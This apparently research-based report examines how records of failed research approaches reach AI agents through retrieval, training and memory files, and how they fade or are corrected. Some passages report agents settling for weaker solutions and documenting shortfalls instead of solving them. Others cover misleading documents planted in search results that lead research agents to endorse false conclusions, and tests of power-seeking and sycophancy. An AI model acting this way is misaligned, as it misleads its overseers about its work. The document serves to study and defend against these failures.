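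Some of the best methods held up better than others outside the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also tested them with Petri, a tool in which one AI model holds realistic conversations with another to draw out bad behavior. The filtered method for power seeking was much safer than the unfiltered one, but the filtered method for sycophancy was worse than the unfiltered one and barely better than no training.

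## What does a record of a failed approach do in each channel?

Reading a record of a failed approach can steer an agent away from that approach, especially if the record explains the failure and names an alternative. A bare log of failed steps can instead keep the agent trying the same approach. Training on such records is riskier, because a model can learn a claim as true even from documents that open with a warning that the claim is false. The evidence comes mostly from coding, physics and search tasks, and none of the training experiments used alignment records.

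### Few failures get written down

*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a 2014 finding that researchers never wrote up roughly two-thirds of the null results from one set of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation. Suppose twelve teams test method M on large models, and it works for three and fails for nine. If all three successful teams but only a third of the others write up their results, three papers will report success and three will report failure. A model trained on those papers and an agent that retrieves them would both get as many reports of success as of failure, although M failed for nine of the twelve teams.

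Lee argues that language models inherit this bias from the literature. The idea is plausible but still a hypothesis, since the paper only proposes experiments to test it. Automated researchers could reduce the problem, since they log their failed attempts anyway and don't need publications for their careers.

The wording of a record of a failed approach can also cause a problem in training. The sentence "Method M does not lower sycophancy in large models" mentions M and sycophancy together, just as a recommendation of M would. This helps with retrieval, because a search for ways to reduce sycophancy can return the record. But training on the sentence could strengthen a model's association between M and sycophancy more than it teaches the model that M does not lower sycophancy.

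### A form for recording failures

*Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (Wang, 2026) tested a way of passing failures from one agent to the next. After a failed attempt, a separate curator agent reads the code, output and notes and fills in a short record. Before the next research agent proposes an experiment, it must mark each record as adopted or rejected and justify the decision. The separate curator is meant to keep the failed agent's own account of a near miss out of the record.

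Each record describes the approach tried, what happened and why it failed, and classifies the failure using fixed lists of values. The last column shows how a curator might fill in the form for M.

| Field | Permitted values | Invented entry for M |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Implementation, communication or method failure | Method failure |
| Scope | Local, limited to certain conditions, or general | Limited to certain conditions (large models) |
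| Degree | Contradicted, partial, inconclusive, unstable, artifact-driven or overclaimed | Contradicted |
| Action | Retry, change method, narrow the claim or abandon the route | Narrow the claim |
| Risk | Low (omission), medium (drift) or high (false progress) | High |
| Recommended alternative | Free text | Train the model on its own non-sycophantic answers |

The system skips most of the steps where retrieval can fail. The agent doesn't have to search for the records or decide whether to open them, and it can't silently ignore one. The results therefore show what dead-end records can do once an agent has read them, but not how often an agent would find them in a large literature.

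### How much the records helped

Wang first tested the records with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 38 scientific coding tasks that a program could grade. In the self-debug condition, the agent had three attempts and saw the code and error output from earlier attempts. The percentages represent small numbers of tasks.

| Condition | Failed attempts it could draw on | Pass rate | Tasks passed | Size of the record or feedback |
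|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 0 | 31.6% | 12 | None |
| Fresh attempt without records | 0 | 31.6% | 12 | None |
| One record | 1 | 36.8% | 14 | 296 tokens |
| Self-debug | Up to 2 | 44.7% | 17 | 1,109 tokens |
| One record distilled from three attempts | 3 | 47.4% | 18 | 795 tokens |

The agent solved two more tasks with a single record, and one more with the distilled record than with raw feedback. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The agent also used the distilled record on a fourth try, after three had failed. It might have solved the extra task on a fourth try with raw feedback too.

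The records were shorter than the raw feedback, but writing them also used tokens. The median task used about 56,000 tokens with self-debug, 53,000 with one record and 101,000 with the distilled record, counting every attempt and the curator. The extra tokens would be easier to justify if many agents later read the same record.

The second test was closer to open research. Wang had agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate a recently proposed pair of equations, in which a current that can form shocks interacts with a wave. Earlier agents had run a series of stress tests and left 58 records, 15 of successes and 43 of failures. New agents then had up to three rounds to solve each of three problems.

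| Records supplied | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 3 |
| Successes only | 1 of 3 |
| Failures only | 3 of 3 |
| Both | 3 of 3 |

Wang suggests that records of failure transferred better than records of success because a method that works on one equation often breaks on a related one, and the records of failure showed where. But there were almost three times as many records of failure as of success, and their advantage was two problems.

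Some of the "failure" records also contained solutions. On the problem where a shock meets a wave, the agent that had only failure records quoted one that gave a viscosity (a damping setting) that had already worked from the same starting conditions. The record also ruled out a much weaker setting that had been safe for smoother waves. The agent's success therefore doesn't show that knowing about a failure is enough. Wang acknowledges that without the working value, the agent would have known what to avoid but not what to use instead.

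The records were less reliable on a different pair of equations. Agents without records solved none of four new problems. With only the old records, they solved two, but on a third those records led them to a method unsuited to the new equations. With records from stress tests of the new equations instead, they solved three, and adding the old records made no difference. An alignment record has the same limitation, because a fix that fails on one family of models may work on another.

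### Lessons from failures in other tasks

Other studies find that agents can learn from failures. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) gave agents lessons from earlier runs in a crafting game and a simulated science laboratory. Lessons from failed runs helped more than lessons from successful ones, and using both worked best. In *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (2026), using both also worked best, but lessons from failures helped about as much as lessons from successes.

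Lessons from failures can also do harm when the agent can't check them. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, lessons without the runs behind them caused the most regressions when they came only from failures (9.3% in one environment and 9.4% in the other). The paper recommends keeping the original runs so that an agent can check the evidence before relying on a lesson. For M, this would mean linking "fails on large models" to the training runs.

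The largest gain comes from agents that analyze satellite images. In *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026), a hint in the starting context, based on failed attempts, raised the average success rate from 23.5% to 69.3%. Success rates on two tasks that the agent had never completed rose to 57% and 52%. The hints described how to avoid earlier mistakes on the agent's training tasks, so using them was more like being coached for a retry than reading about someone else's research.

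### When a history of failure keeps an agent on the same path

Xiao and Yu found the opposite effect when they studied search in fictional worlds. One question asked which organization the curator of an invented event had founded. A chain of four documents about the curator led to the answer, while another chain, about the organizing committee, led nowhere. Before the agent began, the researchers put ten made-up search steps along the dead end into its context, as if it had already taken them. The agent then had 12 tool calls of its own.

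They counted an agent as having switched strategy if at least one of its searches returned mostly documents from the productive route. To separate the effect of the dead end from that of a longer context, they also tested a neutral history of the same shape and nearly the same length:

total drop in switching = (p₀ − p_N) + (p_N − p_D)

Here p₀, p_N and p_D are the shares of runs that switched with no history, the neutral history and the dead-end history. The first bracket is the effect of having a history, and the second is the effect of the dead end. For Qwen3-Next, the shares were 100%, 87% and 23.5%, so having a history accounted for 13 points of the 76.5-point drop and the dead end accounted for the other 63.5.

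Other models were much less affected. The dead end reduced switching by 3.6 to 17.4 points in seven of them, and MiniMax M2.5 always switched. Most agents therefore still found the productive route, but a record of unproductive work sometimes held them back, which an irrelevant history had not done.

It made no detectable difference whether the notes described the steps as the agent's own work or a previous assistant's. In this experiment, the researchers supplied the steps as a written summary instead of a transcript. If the result carries over to research, handing a project to a new agent that reads the old one's log won't prevent the problem.

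### Would a label or an alternative fix this?

The two studies' results may differ because their agents read different kinds of records. Wang's records identified a failure, explained it and recommended an alternative. Xiao and Yu's histories did not label the steps as failures or mention an alternative. Their prompt also told the agent to continue from where it had left off, so an agent that persisted with the failed approach may have been following instructions.

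One of the coding tasks suggests that a clear sign of failure is sometimes not enough to make an agent change its approach. The agent had to predict one person's brain signals from another's. It first trained a neural network, which ran out of time. After seeing the code and the error, it tried the same kind of network with larger batches, then a smaller version, and both ran out of time too. The curator recorded all three attempts as one failed approach, attributed the failure to the time such networks need on an ordinary processor, and recommended linear regression. An agent that saw only this record followed the advice and passed.

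Raw error messages still helped overall, since the self-debug agents passed 17 tasks, compared with 12 on the first attempt. The messages seem to work well when the approach is right but the code has a mistake. When the whole approach is wrong, the agent may need someone to point out what the failures have in common. The fourth agent also could no longer see the old code, which may have mattered as much as the recommendation.

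Another of Xiao and Yu's tests gives some evidence that instructions and presentation matter. Instead of inserting a history, they rigged the first five search results to favor the dead end and let the agent proceed on its own. Among runs that lasted long enough to reach an unrigged search, nine of ten models switched 78–99% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 switched 49% of the time. But many runs ended before that point, so those that continued may not have been typical.

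A direct test would add "this route led nowhere" and "try the curator's biography" to the made-up histories, separately and together. If the first sentence alone restored switching, a plain log with headings that mark failures would be good enough. If only the second did, a record of a dead end that recommends no alternative might have little value. Another version could replace the ten steps with a one-line summary, to test whether the detail in the log leads the agent back to the failed route.

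This matters for the memory files that automated researchers use to carry their work between sessions. If a file lists ten runs of M with slightly different settings, the researcher could take it as a plan for an eleventh. An entry such as "Ten runs of M failed on large models for the same reason; try another method" would probably work better.

### Does training on a denial teach the denial?

In the closest experiments, Slocum and colleagues added warnings to false training documents. The general warning weakened only blatantly false beliefs. They also tried a longer warning that summarized the false claim and pointed out which parts were wrong, and a more conspicuous notice that called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan". Neither did better than the general warning on plausible claims.

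One change that did work was training a model on conversations whose instructions identified the claims as false and told it to pretend they were true. Once the researchers removed the instructions, the model no longer believed the claims. They suspect it had learned to play a role instead of updating its ordinary beliefs. The same instruction was less effective at the top of a document, so it would not be a dependable safeguard in pretraining text.

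These documents resemble a retracted paper with a notice on the first page more than a dead-end record, because each one asserted the false claim after its opening warning. A report that M failed would state the failure throughout, and the model might learn that M failed just as it learns any other statement.

Other results in the same study suggest that models can learn that something didn't happen. One set of documents described the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV Golf league, which he had in fact joined. Another described Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) usually succeeded with claims of these kinds. But it used thousands of documents for each claim, and they described the refusal or withdrawal as an event, with details and consequences. By analogy, a model might learn more from "the team dropped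 M after its large model became evasive" than from "M does not work", though nobody has compared such wordings on research records.

A false fact learned in training can still affect a model's decisions after later training corrects it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false documents and tested them with direct questions and in a game that used the same facts about capital cities. In their main comparison, the models gave the false answer to 95.8–100% of the direct questions. In the game, they made the matching wrong choice only 1.7–14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true documents. Later truthful training restored the correct answers but not the decisions that depended on them.

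They also trained models on misleading Facebook posts about arson arrests during the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. Some models stopped repeating the inflated number of arrests but still said people had been arrested for arson. A model that learns about M's failure only after many favorable papers might have a similar gap between its answers about M and the experiments it plans.

All of these experiments began with text that asserted a falsehood. None tested a model that first encountered M in a report of its failure. That case is easier because the model has no earlier belief to undo, but it will be rare for a well-known method, since the favorable papers usually come first. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) also notes that researchers continue to cite retracted papers. A model can therefore keep encountering a claim after its authors have withdrawn it.

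### Training on the failed attempts themselves

A developer could also train a model on complete logs of failed work, as Wen and colleagues proposed for their automated researchers. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) did this with agents that use the command line. The table shows the average success rates of two Qwen3 models after training on other models' attempts.

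| Training data | 8-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 8,100 successful attempts by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.5% | 20.6% |
| 2,500 failed attempts by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% | 16.1% |
| 8,100 successful attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.6% | 15.4% |

The larger model learned about as much from DeepSeek's failed attempts as from three times as many successful ones by Claude. The paper's explanation is that failed attempts still show how to inspect a system, act and check the result. Learning those skills is different from learning which approaches fail. A model that imitates a failed run of M may learn good habits for running experiments, but it may also learn to try M.

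Ordinary training makes a model more likely to produce the text it sees, whether that text describes a success or a mistake. Reinforcement learning can instead make a bad output less likely. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes an experiment by Toniato and colleagues on predicting chemical reactions. Fine-tuning on 22 successful reactions raised a model's accuracy from 52.9% to 54.9%, while reinforcement learning on the same successes and 748 artificial failures raised it to 58.6%. With 220 successes, fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning. Negative examples may therefore be most useful when a field has few successes to learn from, but someone first has to turn the field's records of failed approaches into a training signal.

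### Agents are poor at abandoning their own failing approaches

Knowing that an approach has failed helps only if an agent changes course. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. One was about controlling a language model's personas, and the other was about detecting data that differs from what a model was trained on. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model use. The papers' original authors reviewed the results and rejected both.

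When AI reviewers criticized their drafts, the agents made small changes, such as rerunning experiments and adding checks. But neither abandoned its overall approach and started again, even though the reviewers never recommended acceptance. The agent working on detection tried and discarded six approaches within 14 hours. With about 110 hours left, it argued that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist and wrote a paper about the negative result. Both agents could start helper agents that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but they rarely used them for a fresh start.

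The setup may have encouraged this, because the agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had no good result. A rerun of the detection project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had many of the same problems. Still, the study covers only two research questions, and newer models may do better.

A larger study, *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), found similar behavior in several newer models. The researchers asked nine agents to carry out follow-up projects that scientists had proposed for 15 of their own papers. None of the 135 submissions met all the scientists' requirements. The researchers read the logs of 64 submissions and found insufficient backtracking in 34, meaning that the agent recognized an unmet requirement but documented it or settled for a weaker solution instead of continuing to work on it. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol noted that its method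 had missed the data-efficiency target and did worse than the baseline on all three new materials, then wrote the paper.

An agent can treat writing down a problem as a substitute for solving it, though reporting a shortfall honestly is good practice and Lee, Kim and colleagues don't count a negative finding as a failure in itself. With a dead-end record, an agent might cite M's failure on large models as a limitation in its write-up and use M anyway. Wang's requirement to adopt or reject each record before the experiment makes this harder, because the agent has to connect the record to its plan while it can still change the plan.

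Agents that give up on an idea too early can also produce misleading dead-end records. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, a reviewer objected that the failure of a few signals could not show that no signal would work. If the agent had put its conclusion in a shared store, later agents might have skipped the whole problem because of six quick tests. The scope field in Wang's form addresses this by distinguishing local failures from general ones. One short run of M on one large model is a local failure, and a curator should need much more evidence before marking it as general.

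## How does each channel fade over time?

What an agent reads can fade within hours, especially when a summary replaces the agent's history. What a model learned in training lasts as long as the model stays in use, but it goes out of date, and the next model has to learn it again. A stored record can outlast many models if people maintain its links and index. The evidence comes from studies of coding, web search, news questions and scholarly links, none of which followed an alignment record over time.

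### Long contexts

Suppose an automated researcher reads a record of method M failing on large models, then works for two days. The record may still be in its context, but hundreds of thousands of tokens of code, logs and other papers now follow it.

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on texts of 8,000 to a million tokens. Each model received one score for lengths up to 128,000 tokens and another for lengths up to a million. The second score was 24.3% lower on average, but the drop ranged from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5% for GLM-4.7 without reasoning. Scores fell most for finding specific items and answering questions. GPT-5.2's retrieval score fell from 88 to 47, but it still scored 98 at learning a task from examples in its context. When a text was too long for a model, the researchers cut out the middle, so part of the average drop came from text that some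 models never received.

How much a model uses evidence also depends on where the evidence appears in the context. *General Decision Models* (2026) found that three models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, used evidence near the middle least, in texts of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

Length may do less harm than competing text. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid sentences such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in other text and asked small models for the code. A language model divides its attention among everything in its context, and the share that goes to the right sentence is roughly:

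a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ e^(sⱼ))

Here s* measures how well the sentence matches the model's query, and each sⱼ measures the same for another piece of text. Suppose, for illustration, that e^(s*) is 100 and e^(sⱼ) is 0.01 for each of 1,000 unrelated pieces. The sentence then gets 100/110, or 91%, of the attention. Adding one more piece that matches equally well would cut this to 100/210, or 48%.

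Neutral text had almost no effect on four of the five models, and one of them stayed above 95% accuracy at 32,000 tokens. In shorter contexts, sentences giving codes for other things also did little harm. But when at least one sentence gave a different code for the river, accuracy fell to 25–52%, depending on the model. Nothing in the text showed which code was right, so even a perfect reader would have had to guess. The experiment is therefore better evidence that length alone is fairly harmless than that conflicting codes make a model forget. Still, favorable papers on M probably distract a model from the record of M's failure more than pages of training logs do.

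A document can also lose influence over a few steps. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B write a plan for household tasks in a text game, then compared its internal activity with and without the plan in its history. The difference was about a quarter as large at the second action after the plan as at the first. The plan may still have had an indirect effect, because both histories included the model's later reasoning, which could repeat parts of the plan. In Qwen3-32B, the difference grew over time instead.

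### When a summary replaces the history

When an agent's context fills up, its software usually has a model summarize the work so far, and the agent continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tested it on 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. The researchers stopped the agent partway, had another model compress the history to about a tenth of its length, and let the agent continue. It then solved 56.7% of the tasks on average across 12 summarizing models, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of them. Compaction may not explain the whole drop, because the agent got no more steps than one successful run had taken, and it could fail a task on a fourth attempt even without compaction.

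| When the summary replaced the history | Web search tasks solved | Coding tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way through | 52.9% | 64.0% |
| Halfway | 42.6% | 72.7% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 34.6% | 86.1% |

Late summaries hurt web search most because the evidence existed only in the context. In coding, much of the progress was in files, which the summaries did not change. Reading a literature is more like web search, so an agent that reads for hours without taking notes could lose much of what it learned when its context is summarized.

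Summaries can also change what a record means. Among runs that failed early, 56.7% had a summary that presented something tentative as settled. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) notes that after compaction, an agent can't tell a plan the summarizer wrote from a fact the agent had established. For example, a summary could turn "Check whether M works at scale" into "M works at scale".

Summaries drop some kinds of information more often than others. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions and found that summaries dropped 6.2% of users' requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. A dead-end record is most like the last group, since its main use is to rule something out.

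The losses also build up, because each new summary starts from the previous one. Salle and colleagues gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth about two. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, put 20 unusual project decisions, such as a ban on a popular database, into a long conversation. After one round of summarizing, 91% of the decisions remained, falling to 62% after two rounds and 46% after three.

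An agent's results may not show any of this. In Salle and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 replicated research papers about equally well whether compaction happened at 160,000 tokens or much later. But the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 with the earliest compaction and about 0.60 when compaction came after 260,000 tokens or more.

### Memory files and rereading

An agent can protect a record by writing it to a file, as the automated alignment researchers did between sessions. Zahn and Chana stored facts outside the context, each under its subject and property, and the model could still answer every question about them after the summaries had lost many of them. But each question named the fact it was about, whereas an agent planning an experiment has to think of looking M up.

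Saving everything doesn't solve this. Salle and colleagues wrote the agent's full history to a file before each compaction and put the file's location in the summary. No model did measurably better, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on replicating papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. A short file that the agent reads at the start of every session may work better than a complete archive that it has to decide to search.

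Keeping one important document is not enough either. Mehta and Datta tested this with Llama-3.1-70B in the same text game.

| What the agent kept | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full history | 56.7% |
| Instructions and the last four messages | 22.0% |
| The same, plus its plan | 20.7% |
| The same, plus occasional reminders of its plan | 24.7% |

The agent had also lost its observations and earlier actions, which the plan could not replace. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) similarly found that shortening the context made older models fail sooner on long sequences of dependent steps. Rereading the record about M just before choosing a method would probably help an agent that still has the rest of its history, but these experiments did not test that.

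Training can also preserve what an agent has read. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) compared training with summarizing, using ten long software conversations and a 7-billion-parameter model. With the full conversation in context, the model answered 90.1% of questions about it correctly. After three rounds of summarizing and new work, it answered 36.8% correctly. A copy trained on facts from the conversations answered 80.4% correctly without any context.

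The training was thorough, with roughly 40–60 short practice conversations for each fact. The researchers also extracted the facts from the complete transcripts, which the summarizing model could not revisit. A fairer test of the two channels would let the summarizing model search the transcripts. The current result shows how much summaries lose, but gives little reason to prefer training over retrieval.

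### Knowledge that stays fixed while the field moves

What a model learned in training cannot fade during a task, but it becomes a smaller part of what the field knows. If a literature doubles in size every D months, the share of it published in the t months since a model's cutoff is:

share missing = 1 − 2^(−t/D)

In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.1's training cutoff was about five months old. If the number of records doubled every 12 months (an invented figure), a quarter of all records would be newer than the model's training data. Seven months later, half would be. The missing records would include the latest evidence against older methods, so the model could keep relying on those methods, much as models keep using library functions that developers have since changed.

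An agent could compensate by searching for newer work, but it would need to know how old its knowledge is. Models are unreliable about this:

- *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o that gave its official cutoff correctly. However, the paper warns that a model's real cutoff can be up to a few months after the stated one.
- *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that models may give a cutoff that is too early while inventing events from long after their training ended.
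- *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) gives the example of Nano Banana, a Google model with a documented cutoff of June 2025, which placed December 2024 in the future.
- *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and other models on 2,226 facts, and found that what they claimed to know differed from what they could answer correctly.

Models may estimate their training cutoff too early because their training data contains little about the last months before it. A simple remedy is to put today's date and the model's official cutoff in the agent's instructions and tell the agent to search for anything published after that cutoff.

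Retrieved documents go out of date too, because a paper stays in the store after the field has moved on. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) examines how outdated documents can override correct answers from a model's training.

### Forgetting during further training

Developers can update a model by continuing its pretraining on newer text, but this can erase some of what it knew. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested for this loss in six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model further on web pages collected after its cutoff, then asked it about news from before and after that date. Five of the six models improved on questions about both periods.

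Those averages hide many individual losses. The table shows results for four of the models on true-or-false questions about events before their cutoffs.

| Model | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 26.0% | 9.3% | +16.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 20.7% | 13.1% | +7.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.3% | 10.4% | +3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2% | 8.5% | −0.3 |

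The percentages are shares of all questions. Across 191 results with different models and settings, gains and losses rose together:

share lost ≈ 0.60 × share gained + 0.025

A training run that corrected 20% of the answers would therefore be expected to turn about 14.5% from right to wrong. Some of these changes are probably guesses that came out differently, since random guessing gets half of true-or-false questions right. Changes on multiple-choice questions were mostly smaller.

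Öncel and colleagues think the averages rose because the new data repeated old material. Only about 30–40% of its web addresses were new, and earlier crawls had already visited the rest. This repetition could favor well-known methods. If forty papers recommending M are still online alongside one that reports its failure, further training may repeat the recommendation forty times as often as the failure.

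Forgetting seems to be fastest at the start of new training. *FOREVER* (2026) trained a small model on a series of tasks and found that its error on earlier tasks rose by 0.0023 per step over the first 60 steps and by 0.0010 per step between steps 120 and 180. Learning something more strongly may not prevent forgetting. *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026) found that the concepts a model learned most strongly tended to be the ones it later forgot most.

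New knowledge can also fade during post-training. In Öncel and colleagues' tests, models retained it through instruction fine-tuning. Preference optimization then slightly reduced the gains in Llama 3.1 8B but increased them in OLMo 2 7B. After release, forgetting is less of a concern because developers rarely make major updates to a model before replacing it.

### Each new model has to learn the record again

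A model pretrained from scratch inherits no parameters from its predecessor, so it has to learn each record again from its training data. With the invented numbers used earlier, a model has a 40% chance of retaining the record about M. If generations were independent, the chance that three in a row retained it would be 0.4³, or 6.4%. Real generations are not independent, since developers probably use similar filters on much of the same text, so a record that one model learned has a good chance of reaching the next, and one too obscure for the first may be missed repeatedly. Larger models may need fewer exposures to learn a record, though, and text written by an older model can pass on what that model retained.

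The record also competes with a fast-growing literature, much of it written with AI. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) ran a detector on computer science papers from the preprint site arXiv. Between 2023 and 2025, the share it flagged as AI-written rose from 2.7% to 23.3% for ordinary papers and from 7.4% to 43.3% for reviews. A second method found smaller rises, from 6.2% to 18.9% for ordinary papers and from 12.9% to 28.2% for reviews. The shares may be lower in other fields. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) found AI-generated text in 2.7% of 7,251 medical articles published since January 2022, although the share was rising. In September 2026, arXiv received 40,363 submissions, its highest monthly total. In October, it began limiting each submitter to two new papers a month, citing an increase in thin, fragmented and machine-written papers.

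If the developer trains on everything, adding more papers doesn't change how many times the model sees an old record. The record has less influence if the developer takes a fixed amount of text from a larger pool, or if the new papers repeat the claim that M works. AI-written reviews could increase its influence by describing M's failure in new words. But language models tend to cite the same few papers, so those reviews may mostly describe records that the model already sees often.

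### What happens to a searchable store

A store of records remains available when the model changes, and a new model can read it on its first day, but links to the records are less durable. *URL Extraction from Scholarly Documents* (2026) cites a 2014 study by Klein and colleagues, who found that one in five articles had reference rot, meaning that a link no longer led to the cited content.

Whole collections can disappear too. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (2026) found 19,248 references in scholarly works to material in repositories that had shut down. Almost 37% of those works cited material that was already gone when they were published, and some references appeared up to 17 years after the repository had closed. An agent following such a reference would learn that a record had existed but could not read it. Alignment records on personal blogs may be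 especially vulnerable.

A web page can remain in training data years after its website has closed. FineWeb, the collection from which Öncel and colleagues drew their text, combines 96 crawls of the web, so a new model can still be trained on a page captured by an early crawl.

Search indexes also need maintenance. Similarity search works only if the same model turned both the question and the passages into vectors. When a developer switches to a better model, it has to convert every stored passage again, and rankings will shift even though the records haven't changed. A new agent may also phrase its searches differently, so a record that its predecessor found easily could drop out of the top results.

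A record doesn't necessarily become harder to find as the collection grows. In Zahn and Chana's tests, similarity search led to correct answers at every size from 100 to 10,000 facts. But among passages nearly identical except for their numbers, the top result was right only 20% of the time. Matching the exact subject and property raised this to 100%. If fifty papers test slight variants of M, an agent could easily retrieve the wrong one unless each record lists the method, model size and result in separate fields.

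### Causes of loss and ways to renew a record

| Channel | What causes loss | How quickly | What renews the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Competing documents in a long context | Within a task, at very different rates for different models | Removing duplicates and rereading the record before a decision |
| Retrieval | Summaries of the agent's history | From the first summary; about half of project decisions gone after three | A short memory file that the agent always reads |
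| Retrieval | The end of a session | Immediately | A memory file or a new search |
| Retrieval | Dead links and closed repositories | Usually over years, but sometimes before a citing paper appears | Archived copies in more than one place |
| Retrieval | A new index or many near-identical records | Immediately for a new index, gradually for similar records | Converting the store again and searching by exact fields |
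| Training | New research after the cutoff | From the cutoff until the model is replaced | A newer model, or retrieval of recent work |
| Training | Further training on other text | Fastest in the first steps | Including older records in the new training data |
| Training | Replacement by a new model | At each new generation | Keeping the record in the next training corpus, in varied wordings |

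## How can a wrong record be corrected in each channel?

Suppose the original paper on method M reported that the method lowers sycophancy in small models. A year later, a second team fails to replicate the result and traces the improvement to a bug in the scoring code, and the authors withdraw the claim. By then, developers have trained several models on the paper and on blog posts that repeat it. The authors can put a notice on the paper within minutes, and any agent that opens the paper afterwards will see it. The trained models will keep whatever they learned until a developer changes or replaces them.

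Nobody seems to have tracked a withdrawn alignment result through either channel. The closest measurements come from studies of corrected laws, invented facts, and retracted papers in other sciences.

### Copies that outlive a correction

The notice on the paper doesn't change the blog posts, summaries and later papers that repeat the claim. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* searched web pages for passages of EU law that have official corrections and found at least 124 errors still in circulation, 91% of them on pages outside EU websites. Of 397 retracted scientific papers, 53% were cited in work published a year or more after the retraction. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) found that editors had added 20.1% of Wikipedia's problematic citations after the cited paper was retracted.

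An agent that finds both the original and corrected versions of a record may not know which one replaced the other. *Officially corrected errors* showed five models the original and corrected wording of 59 legal passages and asked which applied. Without labels, the models chose the corrected version 53% of the time, which is close to chance. When each version had a date and a label identifying it as the original or the correction, the four larger models were right 99–100% of the time and the smallest 65%. These labels made the answer almost explicit, which is what a good correction notice should do.

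Notices in the scientific literature are less uniform. In a press report collected by the AI Incident Database, the research-tools expert Caitlin Bakker says publishers mark retractions in very different ways. Alignment results often appear in preprints and blog posts, where a correction may be only a comment under the post or a separate paper with a different title.

### What one misleading document can do

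An uncorrected copy can do a lot of damage by itself. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied deep research agents, which search many sources and write a long report. They chose a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks and generated documents to support it, keeping a document only if five models with web search all judged it misleading. They then added such documents to the agents' search results and counted the reports that endorsed the false conclusion.

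The main tests paired two open-source agent programs, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three language models each. The table shows averages over these six systems. The tests of style and timing used three misleading documents per task.

| Condition | Reports endorsing the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| No misleading document | 0% |
| One misleading document | 54.7% |
| Three | 61.0% |
| Five | 58.3% |
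| Written as social media posts instead of papers | 37.5% |
| Supplied before the research began | 40.5% |
| Supplied just before the agent wrote its report | 85.5% |

Gemini Deep Research, a commercial system, endorsed the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. *DRNOISE* (2026) describes the same kind of failure, in which agents repeat a false value from a misleading document on tasks they had solved without it.

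The three models in the main tests were among the five that had judged every document misleading. They could recognize the problem when asked to check a document, but as research agents they often didn't check. Timing probably matters because an agent that reads a false claim early still has a chance to find better evidence.

Zhu and colleagues tested two defenses on DeerFlow, which endorsed the false conclusion in 60–76% of reports without them. Telling the agent to treat claims as unverified until other sources confirmed them reduced this to 37–57%. Having a second agent check the finished report claim by claim reduced it to 20–58%, but that agent searched the same collection and could find the misleading documents again. With both defenses, the range was 15–62%, and one model did slightly worse than with either alone.

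These rates may overstate the effect of an honest mistake like the one about M. The researchers wrote the documents to persuade and made sure they were in the collection the agents searched. Some false conclusions were about methods or events that don't exist, so there may have been no document refuting them. Even so, no agent reached the false conclusion without the documents, which suggests that removing a wrong record is more reliable than hoping agents will catch it.

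### Do AI tools recognize retracted papers?

Models without search rarely identify retracted papers. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had received a lot of public attention. All had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training cutoffs. The models identified only 12–18% of the papers as retracted, and their explanations were usually wrong. They wrongly labeled valid papers as retracted in about 0.1% of answers. The models often responded that the abstract didn't mention a retraction, so they may have checked the text for a notice rather than drawing on their training data.

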